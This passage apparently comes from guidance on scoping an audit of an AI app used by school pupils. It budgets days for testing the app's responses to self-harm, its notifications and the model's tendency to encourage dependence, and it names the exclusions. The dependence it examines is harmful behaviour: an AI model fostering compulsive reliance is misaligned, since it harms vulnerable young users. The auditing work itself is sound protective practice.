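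The auditor could then spend 30 days testing how the app responds to self-harm, 15 days testing the notifications with pupils who already use the app, and 10 days examining the model's tendency to encourage dependence and writing the audit report. The scope statement would list the year-long school study and the review of the developer as exclusions. If many of the reports came from pupils who said they couldn't stop talking to the app, the auditor should spend fewer days on notifications and more on dependence. Those reports would also give a public body a good reason to pay for the school study.
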